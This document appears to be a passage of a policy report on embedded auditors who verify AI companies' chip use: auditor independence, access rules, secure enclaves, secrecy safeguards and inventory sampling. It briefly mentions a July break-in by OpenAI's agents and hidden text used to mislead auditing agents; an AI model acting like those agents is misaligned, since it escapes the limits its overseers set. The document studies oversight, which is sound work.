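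The experiment introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A second Gujarat experiment by the same economists, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), more than doubled the chance that a plant received a government inspection, but average pollution did not fall significantly. This suggests that an auditor's presence in a datacenter may not be enough to keep a company honest.

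The change in how auditors are paid would be the easiest to copy. A regulator could charge each AI developer a fee, perhaps in proportion to its chips, and pay auditors from the proceeds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and those companies don't choose their inspectors.

Random assignment is harder to copy because there are so few companies and qualified auditors. Suppose there are three qualified audit firms, but one has sold consulting to the company being audited and another has just hired two of its engineers. Excluding both leaves only one firm to choose. Increasing the number of qualified auditors would therefore help keep them independent.

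Back-checks also need some changes, because technicians can measure a factory's chimney emissions again a week later but can't go back and measure what a chip did last month. A second team would instead have to recheck the first team's records, or a red team could plant violations for the auditors to find.

The fall in pollution probably also depended on the power of Gujarat's regulator to shut plants down. The regulator tended to save that penalty for extreme cases, which would explain why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. Truthful reports about AI chips might not change how companies behave if the body receiving them had no power to act.

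### Inspectors who stay on site

An embedded auditor is on site every day, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who came for short visits. The closest model is the NRC's resident inspector. The NRC has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant, or over a hundred across somewhat more than fifty sites. They are federal employees with an office at the plant. The rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant staff and forbid the operator from announcing their arrival. A resident can stay at one site for up to seven years, and specialists from regional offices come in for work that the residents can't do alone.

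Resident inspectors can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the plant. NRC staff had wanted the reactor shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Its own inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner expense. NRC headquarters made that decision, so no rule about resident inspectors would have prevented it.

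Large banks have far more examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in London lost more than $6 billion in 2012. A Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the bank had left the trading unit's figures out of some regular reports and that the OCC had failed to notice or follow up. The examiners relied on the bank's reports to decide where to look. Auditors who sat in an AI company's offices and read its dashboards would have the same problem, no matter how many there were.

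Examiners who spend years inside a company may also come to see things from its side, a problem known as capture. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had missed the financial crisis. People he interviewed described staff who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One said capture could set in within weeks of starting the job. These impressions come from one institution and don't show how common capture is, but they suggest it can happen well before any rotation schedule would move an examiner.

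### What rotation can do

Rotating auditors is the usual remedy. The OCC moves the lead examiner at a large bank about every five years, and US law sets a five-year limit for the partner in charge of a public company's financial audit. But each move takes away someone who knows the site. If a new auditor needs a year to learn how a cluster normally behaves, that year takes up a fifth of a five-year posting, or half of a two-year one. Staggering the moves helps, because someone who knows the site is always there.

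Rotating audits between organizations may be more useful than rotating individual auditors. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied US banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed timetable. Federal supervisors downgraded banks nearly twice as often as state supervisors did. The timetable did not depend on a bank's condition, so the difference must have come from the supervisors. Taking turns revealed the state supervisors' leniency but did not correct it, since they tended to raise the ratings again at their next examination.

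An AI regime could do the same by having a different organization take over auditing at each site for a few weeks a year. If the second team regularly found problems that the first had not reported, the regulator would have grounds to investigate the first team.

### Government staff, private firms or both

Government auditors can have legal power to enter a site, demand records and handle classified information. They also have no contract with the company to lose. But governments hire slowly and pay much less than AI companies, and elected officials may have their own reasons to want a favorable report.

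The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US agency that would most naturally do this work, is small and unsettled. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests AI models for the federal government. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its safety findings, and Congress began asking why in August.

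Another concern is who directs the center. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could be right, but an auditor isn't independent in the sense needed here if its findings go through a political office before publication.

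Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that six companies each had five large sites with four auditors per site, and that each auditor cost $300,000 a year, including overheads. The 120 auditors would cost $36 million a year, over three times CAISSI's whole budget. That is still small compared with the cost of the hardware, since it would buy only 1,200 H100 chips.

Private auditors can be hired faster and paid more than government auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Miles Brundage and more than forty others, favors a market of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly so that oversight doesn't depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed. It proposes that companies and auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when staff move between the two. It also proposes an accreditation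 program and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US accounting firms.

The current dispute over evaluators suggests that those rules would be hard to satisfy. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Much of the criticism concerns METR, a non-profit that investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties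 to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

A spouse on the board is an ordinary conflict of interest, and the person with that tie usually stays off audits of that company. A shared philosophy isn't a financial interest, and if anything it might make an auditor too harsh. But a company could cite either tie to dismiss an unwelcome finding, so a regime should decide beforehand which ties disqualify someone.

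Excluding everyone with a connection to the labs is probably impossible. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit. This is slightly less of a problem for chip audits, because many of the necessary skills exist outside AI research. Someone who has run a datacenter for a bank, or investigated fraud at an electricity company, could do much of the work.

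A mixed team looks like the best choice. A government official would lead it and hold the legal powers, and licensed private specialists would do most of the technical work. The company would have to win over people with different employers to suppress a finding. Each group might assume that the other has checked something, so the rules should specify who signs each conclusion.

### The terms of appointment

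The table gives one possible set of terms for a mixed team. Most of the terms come from the schemes above. The numbers are judgments that nobody has tested in AI companies.

| Choice | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The regulator draws at random from licensed firms, after removing those with conflicts | The pool may be tiny |
| Pay | A fee on developers goes into a fund, which pays a flat rate | A government could starve the fund |
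| Dismissal | Only the regulator can dismiss an auditor, with written reasons | Companies may be stuck with a poor auditor for a while |
| Team | Four or five people at a large site | Few people know both chips and investigation |
| Posting | Three to five years, staggered, with a visiting team each year | Every change loses knowledge |
| Conflicts | No shares in AI companies, no other business with them, and a waiting period before changing sides | The rules put off good candidates |
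| Reporting | To the regulator and the company's board at the same time | The company will want to see findings first |
| Liability | Protection for good-faith findings, none for fraud or careless leaks | Courts have to decide what counts as good faith |

A large site needs someone who understands accelerators and firmware, a network engineer, someone who can reconcile records as a forensic accountant would, and an experienced investigator to interview staff. Keeping someone on site around the clock would take about five people for that post alone, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works around 40. The NRC needs only two or three resident inspectors per site because they don't try to be present at all times. Datacenter auditors could also avoid constant presence by visiting at unpredictable hours and leaving sensors running between visits.

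The waiting period matters because an AI company can offer an auditor several times a government salary. US law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their agency. A year is probably too short for AI, because an auditor's inside knowledge may be worth a lot and a signing bonus could easily cover a year without work. A longer ban would be safer if the regime paid auditors while they waited.

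Reports need to reach someone outside the company before the company can change them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting companies correct factual errors through a set procedure that doesn't give them undue influence over the conclusions. In an audit of chip use, auditors who suspect a hidden training run should be able to skip this procedure and go straight to the regulator, because telling the company would give it time to erase the evidence.

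Auditors who fear a lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will write cautiously, but full immunity from lawsuits would give them less reason to be careful. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal safe harbors only for auditors who follow established best practices. Embedded auditors also need protection from subtler retaliation, such as having a badge revoked or being shut out of meetings, which the regime should treat as obstruction by the company.

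### How much assurance to ask for

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the conclusions deserve. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine the whole organization.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
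- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims as given.
- **AAL-4** lets auditors rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

As of January 2026, the paper considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organizationally, and recommended pilots of both.

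AAL-2 is too low for an audit of chips, because the audit is meant to catch a company that lies about what its chips are doing. An auditor who can rule out a large undeclared job, even if the company tried to hide one, has reached AAL-4 on that one question. This may be easier than reaching AAL-4 for a whole company, since chips can be counted and use a lot of power, while managers could mislead an auditor about their safety culture in too many ways to list.

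The first embedded audits should therefore be treated as pilots, and their reports should list every company statement that their conclusions depend on. For example, auditors might conclude that three sites ran no undeclared training above a certain size, provided that the company's list of chips is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that conclusions lapse when their assumptions stop being true. In a chip audit, that could happen as soon as new servers arrive.

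### Where law and practice stood in December 2026

In the United States, AI companies have voluntarily promised to hire auditors, and several bills would go further. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

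The dates came only on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

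The published terms leave most of the choices in the table open. The word "hire" suggests that each company will select and pay its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditor's job is to assess model safety, so a company could keep the promise without letting anyone count its chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the datacenters that AI developers rent, did not sign, so an auditor hired by Anthropic would have no automatic right to enter an Amazon building where Anthropic's models run.

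Anthropic has proposed legislation on private auditing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. That condition is too weak, because a lab could pay the same fee whatever the result and still base its decision to renew the evaluator's contract on that result.

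Members of Congress disagree about who should examine AI companies. The original FRONTIER Act would have required independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Hashim and colleagues report that its revised version and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also include civil penalties and let states set stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of one of its sponsors.

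The SAFE AI Act's evaluators are the closest thing in US politics to embedded auditors, though their job would be to test models. They might also have reason to examine hardware, because the draft would let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include computing power. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

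California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and now in force, relies mainly on disclosure. It makes large developers publish their safety practices, including how they use outside evaluators. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for annual independent audits that would have begun in 2030. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

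The report's list of contributors illustrates how small the field is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that companies file under the law.

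## What auditors may see, and how secrets are protected

In September 2026, frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They have not said exactly what that access includes. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

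On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

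"Employee-level" access is a vague standard because employees see very different things. A datacenter technician can open a server rack but probably can't read research code, while the reverse is usually true of a researcher. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, is more precise. It would give evaluators the same access as the developer's internal risk team or the team that runs the system under test. But a risk team may have no reason to enter machine rooms or check delivery records, so chip auditors need their own access specification.

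### What each kind of access is for

The table lists nine kinds of access and the question each would help answer. The ratings and suggested rules are untested judgments.

| What auditors examine | Question it answers | Sensitivity | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine rooms | How many chips are there, and has anyone moved or rewired them? | Fairly low | Continuous |
| Chip inventories | Do purchase, delivery and repair records match the machines? | Fairly low, though they reveal spending plans | Continuous |
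| Job logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips, for how long and for whom? | Medium, since the size and timing of jobs reveal research plans | Continuous |
| Telemetry | Were the chips busy when the logs show them idle? | Medium | Continuous |
| Code repositories | Does a job do what its label says? | High | On request, for sampled or suspicious jobs |
| Internal messages | Did staff discuss work that is missing from the records? | High, and often personal | On request, for a stated reason |
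| Model weights | Is the company running the model it declared? | Extreme, since a thief could run the model | No viewing or copying, only agreed checks on the company's machines |
| Customer data | Is a job really serving customers? | Extreme, and it belongs to other people | No raw data, only totals |
| Staff | What explains a discrepancy? | Varies | Interviews on request, without managers present |

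A chip audit mostly needs the information in the first four rows, and leaking it would do limited damage. The dispute over secrecy is mostly about code, messages and weights. Apollo Research says that deep inspection of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's skills and behavior, requires access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. But an auditor checking only that a training run stayed under a size limit needs to know how many chips it used and for how long, and mostly doesn't need to know how the model was trained.

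Narrow access can work well when the rule is narrow. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned type of missile. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) use this example but warn that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a banned item is present. If a rule restricts a kind of research instead of an amount of computation, auditors will have to read code and work out its purpose.

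The specification also has to cover refusals to give auditors access. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to refuse, because privacy law limits access to some data and export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes fast, independent mediation of disputes. If a company refuses without adequate justification, auditors should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as financial auditors do. In a chip audit, that could mean counting the disputed chip-hours as undeclared.

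Auditors need some secrecy too, because a company that knew which jobs they planned to check could tidy up only those records. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

### Whole-lab inspection

The fullest proposal for access is whole-lab inspection, which Choussat and Khoja published in August 2026. Inspectors would see about as much as a company's chief information security officer but would have no power to operate anything. The proposal has four parts:

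- Inspectors work in the company's offices and datacenters, next to its staff, and can examine the hardware by hand.
- They have read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code and telemetry.
- They can question employees about their work.
- AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, search the company's data for possible violations, which inspectors then review.

Choussat and Khoja argue that this would be easy to set up because companies already monitor themselves closely. Companies log experiments and jobs to track their computing power. According to the essay, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate work. Giving inspectors access could be as simple as connecting them to these systems.

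Whole-lab inspection could enforce rules that a chip count can't. To look for forbidden automated AI research, inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and check whether they were meant to make models more capable. They could also monitor how much compute the company uses to run its own models internally, and how long agents work without supervision. If a rule limited post-training, they could measure how much a model had improved and see which skills its training data targeted.

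The essay is mainly about an agreement between the United States and China, but the domestic case is simpler because no rival state would have to agree, and a company that refused to admit inspectors could face penalties under domestic law. Choussat and Khoja expect that, after a political shock, a government could quickly introduce inspections at home and make unauthorized training runs extremely difficult.

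Choussat and Khoja play down the loss of trade secrets because foreign states can already steal them through spies and hacking. This argument is weaker in the domestic case, because American AI companies also worry about each other, and a competitor can't lawfully do what a foreign intelligence service does. However, Choussat and Khoja point out that competitors already learn a good deal because employees often change jobs, publish their research and post breakthroughs on internal chat.

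### Does it really need no new technology?

Choussat and Khoja claim that inspectors could verify detailed restrictions "without needing a single new invention". They are right that the parts exist, since companies can already issue badges and read-only accounts, and people know how to conduct interviews. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that greater access, such as physical inspection of datacenters, can often substitute for missing technology. But they thought most of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research and development.

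The essay argues that the parts would catch a company trying to hide something, but it reports no trial. It compares inspectors to air-traffic controllers and cites inspections of banks, nuclear plants and nuclear warheads. The banking precedent is mixed, given what JPMorgan's resident examiners missed. Warhead inspectors could count objects, which is much easier than deciding what a piece of research code is for. A company's monitoring covers only the devices it chooses to monitor, so a few conspirators could avoid it by talking on private phones.

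The AI agents are the newest part of the proposal and the hardest to judge. If an agent read a million messages a month and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewing the 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or half of one auditor's month. That workload is manageable, but nobody knows how many real violations the agent would miss, particularly if staff knew it was reading their messages and chose their words carefully.

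*Frontier AI Auditing* is more pessimistic about how soon auditors could rule out deception. In January 2026 it estimated that this might be possible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, partly because ruling out deception would require logs that reveal any tampering and hardware that can prove what it ran. The two views are closer than they look because the paper's top level is meant to detect even relatively small hidden jobs, whereas whole-lab inspection might be good enough to detect a training run that occupies thousands of chips and dozens of people. Companies could start whole-lab inspection with existing tools, but its detection rate will be unknown until someone tests it.

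### Letting code look instead of people

The opposing view is that people are poorly suited to examining secrets, because inspectors notice many things and can recall them later (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). A computer program can be limited to releasing one agreed answer, and both sides can read all of its code before it runs. For example, a program could read a company's job logs and tell the auditor only how many chip-hours went to training.

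Protecting secrets usually depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The enclave gives each side a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, a process called attestation. Each side sends in its secrets only if the fingerprint matches the code it approved.

Harack's example is a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

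1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server holding a stand-in for a secret asset, along with a mock version of it. Anthropic's asset was a model and the institute's was a set of test questions.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test without seeing the assets themselves.
3. Both sides reviewed the code and signed it.
4. The servers sent the model and the questions over encrypted links to an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip, on Microsoft's cloud.
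5. The enclave ran the code, gave the result only to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

Nothing in the demonstration was secret. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The test was too small to support Harack's claim that the approach could be applied at scale today. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test did not show two organizations protecting real confidential assets.

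A later pilot did. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside groups had tested one of Google's Gemini models with unpublished prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), says legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing speed.

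It also describes two gaps. Google could not easily remove all its proprietary code from the software, so the evaluators had to accept some code they couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the statement about what the enclave was running, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were evaluating more than the design intends.

Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding 28 issues in one enclave-based system. Eight were severe enough that attackers could have used them to bypass the system's privacy protections.

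For a chip audit, the main weakness of an enclave is that it can't detect whether its input is complete. If a company deletes a secret job from its log before submitting it, the approved program will run correctly but produce a wrong total. As a longer-term solution, Harack proposes that the hardware fingerprint each computation's data as it runs, so that a later substitution could be detected. The checking would then take place in a secure datacenter that both sides oversee.

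A program also checks only for what somebody thought to look for. An auditor reading the logs might notice that a customer-service job always runs at night on the chips of a supposedly cancelled research project, while a program that only totals hours would miss it.

A sensible arrangement would let human auditors examine machines, logs and staff, but let only approved programs read weights and customer data. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that could suit customer data. A language model summarizes private records inside an enclave, which releases only totals, with random noise added to protect individuals. Auditors could use a similar system to check that a cluster reported as serving customers is doing so. Google says the system's guarantees are subject to known weaknesses in current enclaves.

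### Safeguards and what they cost

People will still have to read some code and messages, so a regime needs ways to stop them from passing on what they learn. Most of these methods come from other industries. For example, companies planning a merger let a small team examine sensitive files in a "clean room" and keep that team out of commercial decisions. Each method makes the auditors' work harder in some way.

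**On-site reading rooms.** Auditors read code and messages in a locked room, on computers with no internet connection. They can't use their usual tools. If the company supplied the computers, it could watch what the auditors read, so the regulator should supply them. The company could inspect the computers before use.

A ban on copying stops auditors from leaving with files, but the company could then delete evidence before anyone else sees it. Auditors should be able to order a sealed copy that stays on site and that neither side can open alone.

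**Logged queries.** A log of every search the auditors make would help catch an auditor who looked up things unrelated to the audit. But if the company could read the log immediately, it would learn what the auditors suspected. The regulator could therefore hold the log and show it to the company after a delay, or sooner if there were signs of a leak.

Auditors can be split into two teams, one that reads code and one that examines chips and logs, so that no ordinary member of either team sees everything. But some violations show up only when someone compares the code with the chips and logs, so at least one senior auditor needs access to both. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that shared auditors could carry information between competitors. Auditors who read code should therefore work on only one company, though this further shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

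**Cooling-off periods.** The waiting period before an auditor can join the audited company should also cover its rivals, at least for anyone who has read its code. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so much of what an auditor knew would be out of date after two years. Paying half salary during a two-year wait would add 25% to the total pay of an auditor who had served four years. That might still not attract good candidates, since the same article lists pay of $80,000 to $130,000 a year for international arms inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies. Auditors who only count chips learn less and could have a shorter wait.

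The rules could **limit what auditors publish to a list of findings agreed in advance**, such as the share of chip-hours they accounted for and whether they found an undeclared training run. Technical details would go only to the regulator. A company could use the list to suppress bad news, however. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about the nature of their access. A company should therefore have no veto over a listed finding, and auditors should state in every report where the company refused access.

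### Auditors as a security risk

Even honest auditors make a company less secure, because they give spies and hackers more people to target. Suppose 2,000 employees can each see a tenth of a company's secrets. Twenty auditors who could see everything would increase the number of insiders by only 1%, but they would increase exposure by 10%, as much as 200 more employees would. If each auditor could see only a quarter of the secrets, exposure would increase by 2.5%.

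Read-only access prevents an auditor, or someone who has stolen an auditor's password, from sabotaging a training run, but it doesn't prevent theft. Model weights need the strictest rule because a thief can use them immediately, whereas stolen code or research notes still take skill and many chips to exploit.

An outside AI agent searching company data would need access to a huge amount of confidential material, and the company could instruct its own agent to overlook things. Staff could also hide text in documents to mislead either agent. The safest arrangement is probably for the auditors to choose an agent that runs on an isolated machine inside the company and can send its results only to them.

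Choussat and Khoja's point about existing leaks may hold for companies with weak security. But as a company improved its security, auditors with broad access would account for a growing share of the remaining risk.

### Sample rules for two sites

The table applies these choices to an invented company with a 20,000-chip datacenter and a research office of 300 people. The time limits are illustrative. If auditors had specific grounds to suspect a hidden training run, the regulator could give written approval for wider access to code and messages, without telling the company why.

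| What auditors examine | Datacenter | Research office | What may leave the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine rooms | Entry at any hour, without notice, within ten minutes of arrival | Same terms for any room with AI servers | Chip counts, serial numbers and photographs of seals |
| Chip inventories | Live, read-only | Live access to orders and transfers | Totals and discrepancies |
| Job logs | Live copy to a machine that the auditors control | Owner and stated purpose of every job | Job numbers, dates and chip-hours |
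| Telemetry | Live power, utilization and network readings | Same for any AI servers, otherwise none | Summaries, with raw data for the regulator if disputed |
| Code repositories | Only the code needed to re-run a sampled job | Reading room, within 24 hours, for two named auditors | A written finding, with no code |
| Internal messages | Live access to maintenance and scheduling channels | Searches for a stated reason, after an independent lawyer removes legal advice and medical matters | Relevant extracts, to the regulator only |
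| Model weights | An approved program compares fingerprints on the company's machines | No access | "Match" or "no match" |
| Customer data | An approved program produces totals | No access | Totals too broad to identify a customer |
| Staff | Private interview with any technician the same day | Private interview with any researcher within two days | Findings without names, unless the regulator needs a witness |

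## Counting the chips and keeping track of them

Embedded auditors must first establish how many AI chips the company has and where each one is. They then have to keep that record correct while technicians install, repair and move machines every day. Many of the methods accountants use to track warehouse stock also work here. The hardest part is finding chips that the company left off its list.

### The procedure in order

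1. The company declares every chip it owns, rents or has on order, as of a fixed date and hour. The list gives each chip's model, serial number, server, rack, site and status, such as running, spare, under repair or in transit. Without a fixed hour, a truckload of chips could appear in two counts or in neither.
2. The auditors compare the list with sales records, which they get directly from the chip's designer, the server maker and any resellers. The designer may know only which server maker bought a chip, so the auditors need the server maker's shipping lists to follow it to the company. If the company designs its own chips, they use delivery records from the foundry and the packaging firm.
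3. The auditors check on site that the chips match the list. Shavit notes that a serial number is often burned into the chip, where an inspector can read it both physically and digitally. Auditors should do both, because a technician can move a label and the company's software can report a false number. If the chip has a secret key, they can also ask it to sign a random number. A short speed test then shows whether the chip works and is the declared model.
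4. The auditors put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the servers and cameras over the aisles and loading docks. Seals on rack doors would be of little use at a large site, where technicians may open racks several times a day to replace faulty parts. Seals on the server cases last longer.
5. Technicians log every arrival, repair and removal, with the serial number, reason and destination. Yesterday's total plus arrivals minus departures should equal today's total.
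6. The auditors recount a random sample at times the company can't predict.

The datacenter in the earlier example has 20,000 chips, which would fill about 2,500 servers with eight chips each. Management software can read all the serial numbers in minutes, but Shavit assumes that one inspector can physically verify at least 1,000 chips a year, including a search for signs of tampering. At that rate, inspecting the whole site would take 20 inspectors a year. It makes more sense to read every chip electronically and physically inspect a sample to check that the electronic readings are accurate.

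### How many chips to check

Let *d* be the share of records that are false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − *d*, so *n* independent checks all pick true records with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*), which is roughly 3 divided by *d*.

| Share of records that are false | False records among 20,000 chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
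|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If 1% of the records were false, the same 299 checks would be enough for 200,000 chips. At a smaller site, auditors can make somewhat fewer checks by never drawing the same chip twice, which reduces the last figure in the table to about 2,780 for 20,000 chips.

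A forbidden training run that takes thousands of chips would put this site in the first row, where 29 checks are enough. The second row is still a sensible target, because a company could spread the missing chips over several sites. The third row requires ten times as many checks, and the extra checks would mostly uncover clerical errors.

The formula assumes that an auditor always recognizes a false record. If a good forgery gets past the auditor half the time, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the number of checks required doubles to 598.

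Sampling from a company's list also can't reveal chips that were left off it. If a company bought 22,000 chips and declared 20,000, every declared record could be true, and checking them all would not reveal the other 2,000. Auditors therefore need to pick chips from the list and look for them in the datacenter, pick chips in the datacenter and look for them on the list, and compare the whole list with the sales records. A computer can do the last comparison for every chip, without sampling.

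#### Why the auditor has to choose

If the company picked the 299 chips, it would pick ones that were in order, and there would be no chance of detection. Advance notice is nearly as bad, since a day may be enough to bring missing chips back from another building. The auditors should draw the sample only after the company has finalized its list, and should reach the racks within minutes. They could roll dice in front of the company's staff to show that the choice is fair. They can also check suspicious chips, but those don't count toward the *n* in the formula.

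#### Missing blocks and scattered losses

Checking whole servers is quicker than checking chips picked individually, but it gives fewer independent samples. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 chips are missing and the auditors open 38 randomly chosen servers, checking all eight chip positions in each. This covers 304 positions but involves only 38 random choices. If 25 servers are missing all their chips, the auditors have about a 32% chance of opening at least one of them. If each missing chip came from a different server, their chance of finding a gap is about 96%. Picking 299 chips individually gives about a 95% chance in both cases, but the auditors would have to open around 280 servers.

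A missing block of chips is easier to notice in other ways, because it leaves empty racks and unused cables, and the chips probably left together through one loading dock. Scattered losses look like ordinary breakdowns, and each may have a plausible explanation. Auditors should therefore also keep a running total of unexplained losses, because a site that loses 50 chips a month has lost 600 after a year.

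If 0.5% of an honest company's records contain errors, a sample of 299 records has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions and perhaps enlarge the sample, but it isn't proof of cheating.

### Where chips can disappear from the records

A company that wants to hide chips has to make several sets of records agree, including some kept by other firms. The table lists the most likely methods and where the records would conflict.

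| Method | What the company does | Records that would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped units | Puts a dead or weaker chip in place of the listed one and moves the label | The label and the chip's electronic identity, or the declared model and the speed test |
| Chips marked as broken | Writes off working chips and moves them elsewhere | The repair log and the maker's record of returns, or the scrap list and the recycler's receipts |
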